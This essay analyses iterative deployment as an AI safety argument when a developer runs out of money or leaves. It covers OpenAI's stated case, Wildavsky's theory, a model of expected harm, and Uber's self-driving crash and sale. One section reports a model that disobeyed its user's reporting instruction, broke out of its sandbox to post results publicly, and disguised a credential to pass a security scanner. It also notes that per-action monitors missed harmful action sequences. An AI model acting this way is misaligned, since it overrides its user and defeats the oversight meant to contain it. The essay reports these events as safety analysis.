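# Iterative deployment as a safety argument when the developer runs out of money or leaves

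## The argument for learning by deployment, and what it assumes about the developer

Iterative deployment means releasing an AI system in stages, learning from how people use it, and correcting that system or its successors. Some AI developers, including OpenAI, defend this practice as a safety measure as well as a way to reach customers. They argue that no laboratory test reproduces the conditions of real use, so some faults will appear only after release, and that it is better to find those faults early, while systems are weak and have few users.

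Under this argument, the company that built the system is usually expected to fix the problems found after release. But companies run out of money, sell their assets, change their business or lose the people who understood the product. OpenAI does not discuss what happens then in the three texts where it sets out the argument most fully.

### OpenAI's case

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a text-generating model. GPT-3 was hosted, meaning it ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could change it or switch it off for everyone at once. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), written by eight OpenAI staff members, describes how the company started with a private beta, limited how much each customer could use, tried unfamiliar uses with a handful of customers, and reviewed incidents afterwards.

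Much of what OpenAI learned was that it had prepared for the wrong abuses. Staff had expected political disinformation, and they capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study later showed that the caps had little effect on rule violations. Meanwhile, the company caught hundreds of actors misusing the model for a far wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. Academic test sets were a poor guide to these abuses, so staff built their own classifiers, which they also used to filter training data.

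That is fair evidence for the narrow claim that use corrected a careful but mistaken forecast of misuse. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, without incident statistics, and concerns faults that OpenAI could fix by changing its own servers. OpenAI concedes the last point in a footnote, which describes the lessons as most relevant to others who offer models the same way.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later set out the general theory. It contrasts two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, might arrive. If AGI arrives in one jump, work on today's systems is only practice, and developers should treat those systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now holds that AGI will be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In such a "continuous world", the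 way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. This benefit depends less on the developer's survival than the others do, because the public keeps what it has learned about a technology even after its developer is gone.

The text cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and OpenAI foresees releasing riskier models only to trusted users or into constrained settings.

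### One loop, from fault to fix

OpenAI's best example of learning by deployment dates from July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company gave the model to a limited number of its own staff and watched what it did.

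The model did things that the existing tests had not covered. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they met a technical barrier, but this one kept trying. In one task, its user had told it to report results only on an internal channel, while the public project's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its results publicly. In another task, it disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI's controls mostly checked single actions, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together did something nobody would have approved.

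OpenAI paused access. Its researchers turned the incidents into new evaluations. They had found that the model was bad at remembering its instructions over long runs, so they trained it to do better. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it and alert the user, and they made long sessions easier for users to inspect. Then they replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

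OpenAI found the fault while deployment was still small and made improvements in response, as the theory promises. It gives no figure for the improvement and warns that the replays could not reproduce the original sessions exactly. The conditions were also about as favourable as they get. OpenAI was rich, the users were its own employees, it controlled every machine that held a copy of the model, and the people who saw the fault worked alongside the people who could repair it.

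Even so, the model's public submission spread. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries went on to cite it. The content was a harmless improvement in training technique. If it had been harmful, pausing the model would not have retrieved it.

### Wildavsky and the virtue of error

The idea is much older than language models. In April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote to the magazine *American Scientist* to defend his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. He denied that the accident had refuted it (Wildavsky 1979, in *Trial Without Error*). He presented a full theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). There he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but held that resilience, learning from error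 how to recover in better shape, is usually the better strategy.

The alternative is anticipation, which means foreseeing hazards and regulating trials so that errors never happen. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a long review of Wildavsky's book by the sociologist James Short, sets out Wildavsky's reasoning. Nobody can be certain of the effects of a new thing. The same things can bring both safety and harm, so banning them to prevent the harm also gives up the safety. A society should therefore try new things on a small scale and keep exercising its ability to recover. Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict the change well and know what to do about it. Where either is missing, he thought, prevention may do more harm than good.

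Under Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", the stability of a whole system depends on letting its parts take risks and sometimes fail, and he used the rule to warn against governments rescuing large firms. In his theory, a bankruptcy can be one of the ways society learns. The whole economy learns through many decentralised trials, and any single company is expendable. OpenAI's version relies on one company to both learn and make the repairs, which makes that company much less expendable.

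The two versions of the argument have different implications when a developer fails. Wildavsky's could still hold if someone else learns the lesson and the hazard either ends with the company or passes to a competent successor. A chatbot that shuts down when its owner stops paying for servers meets the second condition, but a car or a medical implant may not, because it stays in use.

Short doubted Wildavsky's assumption that the short-term interests of companies fit the kind of trial and error that makes people safer, writing that it "has not often stood up to empirical inquiry". He also objected that adding up benefits across society ignores who is harmed by the errors, and an improved average will be little comfort to people whose lives suffer from someone else's experiment.

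### Five premises

Taken apart, the argument is a chain, and each link leans on the developer to a different degree.

1. Use reveals the fault, and does so while the harm is still small. This needs users, and a fault that shows itself in a mild form first. It does not need a surviving developer, since faults go on appearing after the company has gone.

2. The developer hears of the fault. With a hosted system it can look for itself, as OpenAI did in both of its cases. Otherwise it relies on reports from customers or outside researchers, and someone has to be there to receive them and recognise what they mean. A successor could do this, if people know that there is one.

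3. The developer can afford the fix. A fix here is any change that removes or reduces a known hazard in a system already in use, so it includes a recall or a withdrawal as well as a software update. The July 2026 repair took researchers, retraining, a new monitoring system and a period without the model. The money has to be there when the fault appears, which may be long after the sale. This link depends wholly on a developer, or a stand-in, with funds and staff. Even wealth does not guarantee it: about six people told Fortune that OpenAI never gave its long-term safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised, as Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalled.

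4. The developer can deliver the fix to every copy. For a hosted system one change on the servers is enough. A device in somebody's home needs an update channel that still works, and so normally a company that still runs it. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the link is missing from the first day, whether or not the publisher survives.

5. The developer carries the lesson to the next system. For that there must be a next system, and people who remember the last one. Publication can replace some of this, though probably not the unwritten part.

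The last link can fail even in a healthy company. Jan Leike, who wrote the 2022 lessons with seven others, left OpenAI in 2024 along with Ilya Sutskever. The two had led the long-term safety team, which the company then dissolved. Leike said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to a Fortune (2025) article on the departure of Steven Adler, another co-author. Miles Brundage, the first-listed author, had also left.

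Deployment can also pass on the wrong lessons. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes how users' choices among a model's outputs can shape the training of later models. Those choices then act as a reward that nobody designed and developers can hardly inspect, and this reward may conflict with the safety training.

Learning by deployment improves safety only if every step in the argument holds. If a company learns of a fault but cannot pay to repair it, the system is no safer. How much safety is lost depends on how likely the developer is to disappear and how long its system stays in use afterwards. A simple model can make this relationship precise.

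### Objections, and how far the replies go

Few of the critics deny that developers learn from use. They object to how little caution developers take before deployment and to who bears the risk while they learn.

Brundage disputes OpenAI's account of GPT-2 and the burden of proof he thinks it encourages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3, but held back the full model for fear of misuse. It then released a partial version and, months later, the full model. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this caution to the old belief in a sudden jump. Brundage, who took part in the decision, answered that this belief did not motivate it. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, an early case of iterative deployment. He feared that the retelling would make every concern look alarmist unless the evidence of danger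 was overwhelming: "otherwise, just keep shipping". OpenAI's text does retain testing before release and narrower release for riskier models, but it leaves open who has to prove what. If people worried about a model must prove it is dangerous, most of the proof will come from use, when the developer can only fix the problem.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered iterative deployment sensible for the models of the time, given proper precautions and provided that developers also use it to decide when to stop. He wrote that GPT-2's harmlessness is obvious only in hindsight, and that the point of a staged release was to find out "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". He thought a developer could be bolder with a closed model than with an open one, because it has better options if something goes wrong. Those options are available only to whoever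 controls the servers, and only while that party is still operating.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the one before, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a great deal from their predecessors. The July 2026 case partly supports his doubt, because the long-running model was different enough that tests designed for shorter tasks missed its worst behavior. The case also provides the best reply, which is to make the first release smaller when the jump is large. A small first release limits the harm a surprise can do, but it does not help with faults that take years or millions of users to appear, which are the ones most likely to outlast a company.

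In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagined a drug company announcing that it would deal with a medicine's known dangers by "gradual iterative deployment". Nobody would accept this, because a drug company must first show that its product is safe and effective in controlled trials on volunteers who have given informed consent. Studies then continue after approval.

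Defenders answer that drug trials are themselves staged, from small groups to large ones, and that studies continue after approval because trials miss things. They add that delay also harms people. A review of Wildavsky's book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that exhaustive testing holds back innovative medicines. Defenders also argue that a general-purpose model has too many uses for any trial to cover. These are reasonable points about how much testing to demand, but they do not address Mizrahi's point about consent, which is close to Short's about fairness, or a difference in timing. The evidence from a drug trial stays on file if the manufacturer closes, whereas a promise to fix problems found later depends on the company still being able to keep it.

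The most recent critic, David Robinson, helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rules for handling severe risks, and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches before resigning in 2026. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the systems. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduced the passage. Robinson wants safeguards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), answered that the company does "pause training or hold back models" when it needs to slow down.

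OpenAI has moved some way towards gathering safety evidence before deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published days before Robinson's essay, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, proceeds. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lays out a sequence from sealed research environments through monitored internal use to public release. Whether safety cases suit such a changeable technology is an open question, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI still plans to learn from use but no longer has to rely on that alone. Stronger evidence before release also makes safety depend less on the company still being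 there afterwards.

### Ways for a developer to leave, and four questions

An exit here means any event after which the original developer no longer maintains the system. The developer may go bankrupt, but a solvent company may also close because its backers have lost patience, drop the product for a better business, or sell the code and customer base to a buyer who does not take on the engineers. Key staff may also leave, as in the modern licence-and-hire deal, in which a larger firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. The start-up remains legally responsible for the system but has few people left who understand it. The departures from OpenAI are not an exit in this sense, because other staff still maintain its models.

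These events damage different links. Bankruptcy removes the money first. A change of business can leave plenty of money but nobody assigned to spend it on the old product. After a sale, repairs may continue while the record of past faults is lost. An orphaned system is one that people keep using although nobody is clearly responsible for fixing it, and its residual life is how long they keep using it. A hosted system often has no residual life, because its use ends when the servers close. Closing them also removes the hazard, so closure is a crude fix, though it is hard on anyone who had come to rely on the service.

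Four questions help to tell whether a developer's exit is harmless or dangerous. The first is who can switch the system off, since for some systems nobody can. This question comes before any question of repair because withdrawing a system takes far less skill and money than correcting it.

After a sale, the company that can fix the system may not be the one legally obliged to fix it. The buyer may hold the code and passwords while the obligation stays with the seller, which has no staff. Customers may then have a right to a repair that the seller cannot carry out, or depend on the goodwill of a buyer who owes them nothing.

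Iterative deployment is supposed to produce lessons, held in incident records, test results and the memories of engineers. If the developer closes or leaves, those lessons may pass to a buyer, a regulator or the public, or they may sit unread in an archive. Wildavsky's version of the argument can still hold after the company is gone if the lessons reach other developers.

Learning from errors in deployment means that the errors will harm some people, and compensating them is part of what makes this approach tolerable. If the developer runs out of money or leaves, there may be nobody to pay them. A developer that expects to be gone before people claim compensation also has less reason to look for faults while it is still operating.

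## How the chance of an exit changes the expected harm

The best-known attempt to quantify the case for early release is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked how safe automated vehicles should be before consumers may use them. They estimated that waiting for nearly perfect vehicles could, in some cases, lead to more than half a million avoidable deaths in the US. The estimate covers several decades of road deaths, so it depends on somebody continuing to improve the vehicles for much of that time.

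### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves compared a permissive policy with two strict ones. Under the permissive policy, regulators admit self-driving vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while under the strict ones they wait until the vehicles are 75% or 90% safer. The permissive policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions tested, and waiting never saved more lives in the long term.

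RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the study's 500 possible futures. In one, consumers can buy vehicles in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The vehicles improve until they are about 90% safer by 2035, and they account for 80% of the miles Americans travel 40 years after their introduction. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulation keeps the vehicles off the market until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, and they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

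Some of that gap comes from releasing the cars sooner, because a car that is 10% safer than a human driver starts saving lives on the day it replaces one. The rest comes from the cars improving through use. Driving software improves with experience of varied roads and weather, which small test fleets gather slowly. Waiting could match early release only if the vehicles improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* reported that Kalra compared the cars to learner drivers, whom society allows on the road at a fairly low standard because they need to drive there to become good.

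A year earlier, Kalra had considered a bolder version of the argument in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), which suggests that even cars somewhat worse than human drivers might save more lives overall if early use improved them fast enough. The improved cars would have to prevent more deaths than the early ones added.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, listed "Future net risk improvement justifies taking chances" among the industry's overstated claims in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* (2023), and urged a policy of doing no harm during deployment. Kalra and Groves did not promise that improvement either. Their model estimates deaths from a user's assumptions about the future and does not predict whether those assumptions will come true. In a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's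 *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), they also wrote that a 10% margin might be too permissive given what people expect of machines, and that "a middle ground" might save the most lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that this had no influence on the work.

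*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) has no input for the chance that a manufacturer stops work on cars it has already sold. Users can set the growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars, the timing and extent of adoption, the effect of automated vehicles on demand for travel, their safety at first and over time, and their "upgradeability". A user could imitate an exit by setting the last two low.

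A developer's exit may not matter much for the industry as a whole, since other companies can keep improving their cars. By early 2026 Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in 10 US cities, according to Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, although several of its early rivals had given up. But the exit matters a good deal to people near the cars that developer leaves behind. A car that stays 10% safer than a human driver has nine times the fatality rate of one that has become 90% safer. In RAND's two scenarios, consumers buy the cars, so the cars would probably stay on the road after the manufacturer closed, whereas a company that runs its own robotaxis can take them off the road.

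### A race between the fix and the exit

A small model shows when this difference matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.

Suppose that a released system has one flaw, which does harm at a rate of h per month, measured in units such as injuries or dollars. The rate h does not include the system's ordinary usefulness. Fixes arrive at a constant rate of λ per month and exits at a constant rate of μ per month, so the mean times to a fix and to an exit are 1/λ and 1/μ months. A constant rate means that the chance of the event in the coming month does not depend on how much time has already passed.

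While the developer is present and the flaw is open, either a fix or an exit can happen next. Their combined rate is λ + μ, so the first comes after 1/(λ+μ) months on average, and the expected harm until then is h/(λ+μ). The probability that the exit comes first is its share of the combined rate, μ/(λ+μ).

After an exit, the system stays in use with probability q, and then runs for another R months with nobody to repair it. That adds an average of q·h·R to the harm in the cases where the exit came first. Total expected harm is therefore:

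H = h/(λ+μ) + [μ/(λ+μ)]·q·h·R

If exit is impossible, μ is zero and the expected harm is h/λ. Subtracting this from H gives the change that the possibility of exit makes:

H − h/λ = [μ/(λ+μ)]·h·(qR − 1/λ)

Everything outside the last bracket is positive, so the possibility of exit raises expected harm exactly when qR is greater than 1/λ, meaning that the expected residual life of the system is longer than the mean time to a fix. When the developer leaves, users face an expected qR months of unrepaired use instead of the 1/λ months, on average, that they would still have waited for a repair.

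The exit rate μ does not appear in this threshold, so it affects the size of the change in expected harm but not whether harm rises or falls. A company that is likely to fail does not increase expected harm if its product stops working when the company exits, while even a stable company increases it slightly by selling a product that lasts for decades. The threshold is lower for developers who make repairs quickly, because users lose more when such a developer exits.

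### A worked example

If the mean time is 12 months to a fix and 36 months to an exit, the monthly rates are 1/12 and 1/36, which add up to 1/9. The first of the two events comes after nine months on average, and the exit comes before the fix a quarter of the time.

If the developer cannot exit, expected harm is 12h, or twelve months of harm. If an exit always switches the system off, expected harm falls to 9h, because the system is sometimes shut down instead of running until it is fixed. If the system always runs for 60 months after an exit, expected harm is 9h plus a quarter of 60h, or 24h, which is double the figure with no exit. With a residual life of 60 months, the possibility of exit raises expected harm if the chance that people keep using the system afterward is more than one in five.

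Harm averages 9h in the three-quarters of cases where the developer makes the repair and 69h in the quarter where the system becomes an orphan, which gives the overall average of 24h. Orphaned systems account for about 72% of the expected harm, so a record of the faults that developers have repaired would leave out most of it.

Real systems have more than one fault. If ten were open at once, each with the same chance of repair, the developer would leave an average of 2.5 unrepaired, with about a 59% chance of leaving at least one.

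A developer can lower expected harm below 24h by lasting longer or by fixing problems faster. Doubling the mean time to exit, to 72 months, lowers it to about 19h, while halving the mean time to a fix, to six months, lowers it to about 14h. Faster fixes help more with these numbers, but 14h is still more than double the 6h expected from a developer that works this fast and can never leave.

If the developer pays for harm only while it exists, it can expect to pay for 9h of the 24h. If its expected life falls to 12 months, the total rises to 36h but the part it pays for falls to 6h, so its incentive to prevent harm weakens as the expected harm grows.

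### When the lessons disappear too

Call the value of the lessons for later systems B, in the same units as the harm. If the fix comes first, assume that the developer has understood the fault and B arrives. If the exit comes first, B arrives only if the lessons pass to someone else who uses them, which happens with probability t. The chance that B arrives at all is:

(λ + μt)/(λ + μ)

In the example, that chance is 75% if the lessons never survive the developer's exit and 87.5% if they survive it half the time. If the lessons are the only benefit counted, release is worthwhile when B times this chance exceeds the expected harm. The table gives the smallest B that meets this condition.

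| What happens on exit | Expected harm | B needed if exit destroys the lessons | B needed if the lessons always pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit is impossible | 12h | 12h | 12h |
| The system stops | 9h | 12h | 9h |
| The system runs for 60 more months | 24h | 32h | 24h |

If the system stops and the lessons are lost with the company, the benefit needed to justify release is still 12h, the same as with no exit, because the expected harm and the chance of learning both fall by a quarter. If B is 20h, the expected net gain is 8h when the developer can never leave and 6h when an exit stops the system and loses the lessons. If the system keeps running instead, there is an expected net loss of 9h.

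These are averages calculated before release. Afterwards, the outcome looks worse to the people harmed in cases where the developer's exit came first. Their injuries were supposed to lead to safer systems later. Switching off the product spares others the same injury, but if nobody fixed the fault or passed on the lessons from it, the earlier injuries have not made any later system safer. Mizrahi's complaint about treating the public as guinea pigs is harder to answer when those lessons are lost. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at Leeds, made the same complaint about automated vehicles in Professional Engineering.

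A reasonable gamble remains reasonable even if it fails, provided the developer counted the risk of its own exit when it made the gamble. If a company has a one-in-four chance of leaving first and no plan for its records, claiming the whole of B overstates the benefit by a third. A product may also have been worth releasing for other reasons. RAND's car that is 10% safer than a human driver saves lives from its first day, even if the manufacturer later closes. The car that begins worse than a human driver cannot be defended this way, because only later improvement could justify its early deaths.

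### What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

Constant rates are the least realistic part of the model, because a start-up often knows roughly when its money will run out. Suppose it will close after exactly 36 months, with fixes still arriving at a constant rate. The mean time to exit is the same as before, but only about 5% of faults present at release now outlast the developer, and expected harm in the 60-month case falls from 24h to about 14h. A fault that first does harm in month 24 has a 37% chance of outlasting the company, and its expected harm is about 30h.

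The threshold holds even if the timing of exits changes, but it requires a constant rate of repair. If that rate varies, qR should be compared with the time still left until the fix when the developer leaves. If engineers were a week from finishing, the exit increases expected harm for almost any residual life, but if they had not begun and might never have, their departure adds little harm.

The fault itself can also cause the exit, by causing an accident that closes the company. Suppose that this happens with one fault in three, at the point where the developer would otherwise have fixed it. Exit now comes before the fix half the time, and expected harm in the 60-month case rises from 24h to 39h. If the system stops on exit, harm stays at 9h, but the benefit needed to justify release rises from 12h to 18h when the lessons are lost, because nobody now learns anything from half of all releases.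 Kalra warned of a larger effect, a public backlash against one crash that could "grind the industry to a halt". That would leave few other developers to use the lessons, so t would fall just as exits became more common.

Money also links the two rates. A company in financial trouble may do less safety work before it closes. At the self-driving developers Argo AI and Starsky Robotics, that work ended when the funding did. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a US congressional committee that executives struggling to keep their companies viable might put deployment milestones ahead of safety. If he is right, a high μ tends to come with a low λ and a high h, and the model with independent rates underestimates the expected harm from financially weak companies.

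The model also holds the scale of use constant, although developers usually try to expand. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse a firm that learns about a technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass, but can never scale it back down. They prove that the best worst-case protection is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on growth that a regulator revises as evidence comes in. They also consider harms that people learn to mitigate over time, but which are harder to mitigate at larger scale. In that case, rapid growth both raises h and lowers λ. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time.

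Neither result settles how fast a developer with limited money should go. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model the firm never leaves, so slower growth gives more time for mitigation. Delay helps if the remedy will come from new laws or outside researchers. If it can come only from a developer that is spending its last funds, delay uses up the time that developer has left to act. Rare faults also take longer to appear in small fleets. By RAND's 2016 figures, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match the human fatality rate. That would take 100 cars running day and night more than 12 years, and 10,000 cars six weeks. If a developer took an average of 12 years to find and fix a fault and had a mean of 36 months to exit, it would leave before fixing the fault four times in five.

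Fixes are rarely all or nothing. A departing developer might have no time for a proper repair but still be able to lower a vehicle's top speed or disable a dangerous function. If that removed four-fifths of the monthly harm, expected harm in the 60-month case would fall from 24h to 12h, the same as with no exit at all. Such a restriction can be among the most valuable things a failing company does, provided it works without the company's servers. Updates can also do damage. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that a good safety record may no longer predict future safety once a software update introduces a major problem. An abandoned system receives no new faults from its developer, but the roads around it will change and attackers may find weaknesses that nobody will fix.

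Finally, somebody else may take over. If a new maintainer always appears but takes 24 months to acquire the system, understand it and fix the flaw, expected harm is 15h. That is well below the 24h expected with no successor, but still above the 12h for a developer who never leaves. To match the original developer, the successor has to complete the whole process within the original mean of 12 months. If a successor appears only half the time, and the system otherwise runs unrepaired for 60 months, expected harm is 19.5h. A buyer who keeps the engineers and the incident records can shorten the delay and also raise t, while one who acquires only the code may spend much of those 24 months rediscovering what the previous staff knew.

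## Uber's self-driving unit: a fatal crash, a repaired safety programme and a sale

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber rebuilt the unit's software and safety organisation, and in December 2020 it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora Innovation, a self-driving start-up. Because Uber had owned and run every test car, the sale left no customer with an unsupported vehicle, but it was unclear whether anyone would preserve what the unit had learned.

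### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash largely from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), does not name the victim, Elaine Herzberg, who was 49. Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March, she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's driving system was approaching at about 44 mph, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise.

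The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label changed several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each change discarded the record of her earlier positions, so the software treated her as a new object that was initially stationary. When a label lasted longer, the software predicted that she would move with the traffic in the neighbouring lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to assign the goal of crossing the road to people outside a crosswalk.

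The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds it calculated that she was fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible.

The software then delayed braking by design. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so if preventing a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited one second, a feature called "action suppression". During that second it checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over, but the car gave no alert when the second began. Afterwards the software would brake at its permitted maximum only if doing so could still prevent the crash. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

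The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes. These switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

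The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

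### What Uber already knew

Before the crash, ATG had over 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, was also the safety manager. In autumn 2017 the unit cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, even though their few checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

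Uber's cars had also driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers. Uber had trained its staff to expect people to cross anywhere but had not designed its software to account for this.

This fits poorly with the premise that use reveals unforeseen faults while the harm is still small. Jaywalking was foreseeable, and research on how badly people supervise reliable machines went back decades. Milder accidents had given little warning, since in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had struck the test car. Herzberg's death taught Uber little about the hazard that it could not have worked out beforehand, and mostly gave the company a reason to act.

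The NTSB described the development of driving software as an iterative process that will inevitably expose failures, and it did not object to iteration itself. It said that a developer experimenting on public roads has to expect those failures and put several layers of protection between them and the public, and it criticised Uber for having removed layers.

### Nine months of repairs, and a longer one

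Uber stopped all public-road testing the day after the crash. It closed the Tempe operation in May 2018 and resumed automated driving only on 20 December, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and at no more than 25 mph.

By then the software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for jaywalkers. It no longer waited a second before braking, and it would brake hard even if that could only make a collision less severe. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and avoided the collision. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

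These repairs were easy to make because Uber could keep every car in the garage until they were ready, but fixing the organisation took longer. ATG set up a separate safety department under an experienced outsider and began to build a safety management system (SMS), a method from aviation for making sure a company finds its hazards and acts on them. The NTSB found Uber deficient in all four parts of an SMS.

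Safety policy sets out methods and responsibilities. Uber applied its drug-testing policy so loosely that nobody tested the operator in the crash, before or after it. Safety risk management means deciding when a hazard needs a new control or a change to an existing one, and it should have caught the decisions to disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking and remove the second operator. Safety assurance means continually checking that the controls work, which Uber failed to do when it left the recordings unwatched. The last part, safety promotion, covers training and communication. Uber's phone rule was in a general booklet that operators did not have to sign for individually.

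In May 2019 Uber told the NTSB that the full system would take four to five years. The NTSB judged that the plan "begins to address" the deficiencies, and in November it recommended (H-19-52) that Uber finish putting the system in place. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations.

Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* described an August 2020 update in which ATG announced two further measures, an independent advisory board and the public release of its safety case framework. The framework outlined the claims and evidence that ATG's safety case would need. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, was unimpressed by the "so-called report" and said that a consumer-focused regulator would have required such details from everyone long ago. Publication did mean that the framework could remain available after its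 developer left, and Uber announced its exit within four months.

### Paying to leave

The unit could still raise money after the crash. Toyota, its supplier Denso and the SoftBank Vision Fund invested $1 billion in 2019, in a deal that valued the unit at $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). But Uber as a whole was losing money, and a self-driving programme confined to slow, limited testing was years from earning any.

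Uber gave Aurora the unit and $400 million in cash in return for about 26% of Aurora, so Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) was right to put the word "sell" in quotation marks. The unit's employees and outside investors received another 14% of Aurora. Chapman and Hull's *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020) reported that the deal valued the unit at roughly $4 billion, 45% less than the year before, and Aurora at $10 billion. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, joined Aurora's board.

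So Uber kept a financial interest in whether its former unit's work succeeded, unlike a seller that takes only cash. A bankrupt developer could not have offered those terms.

All of ATG's roughly 1,200 staff were due to move to Aurora, tripling its workforce, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). That implies a combined company of about 1,800. Fourteen months later Aurora employed 1,600, so some ATG or Aurora staff had evidently left.

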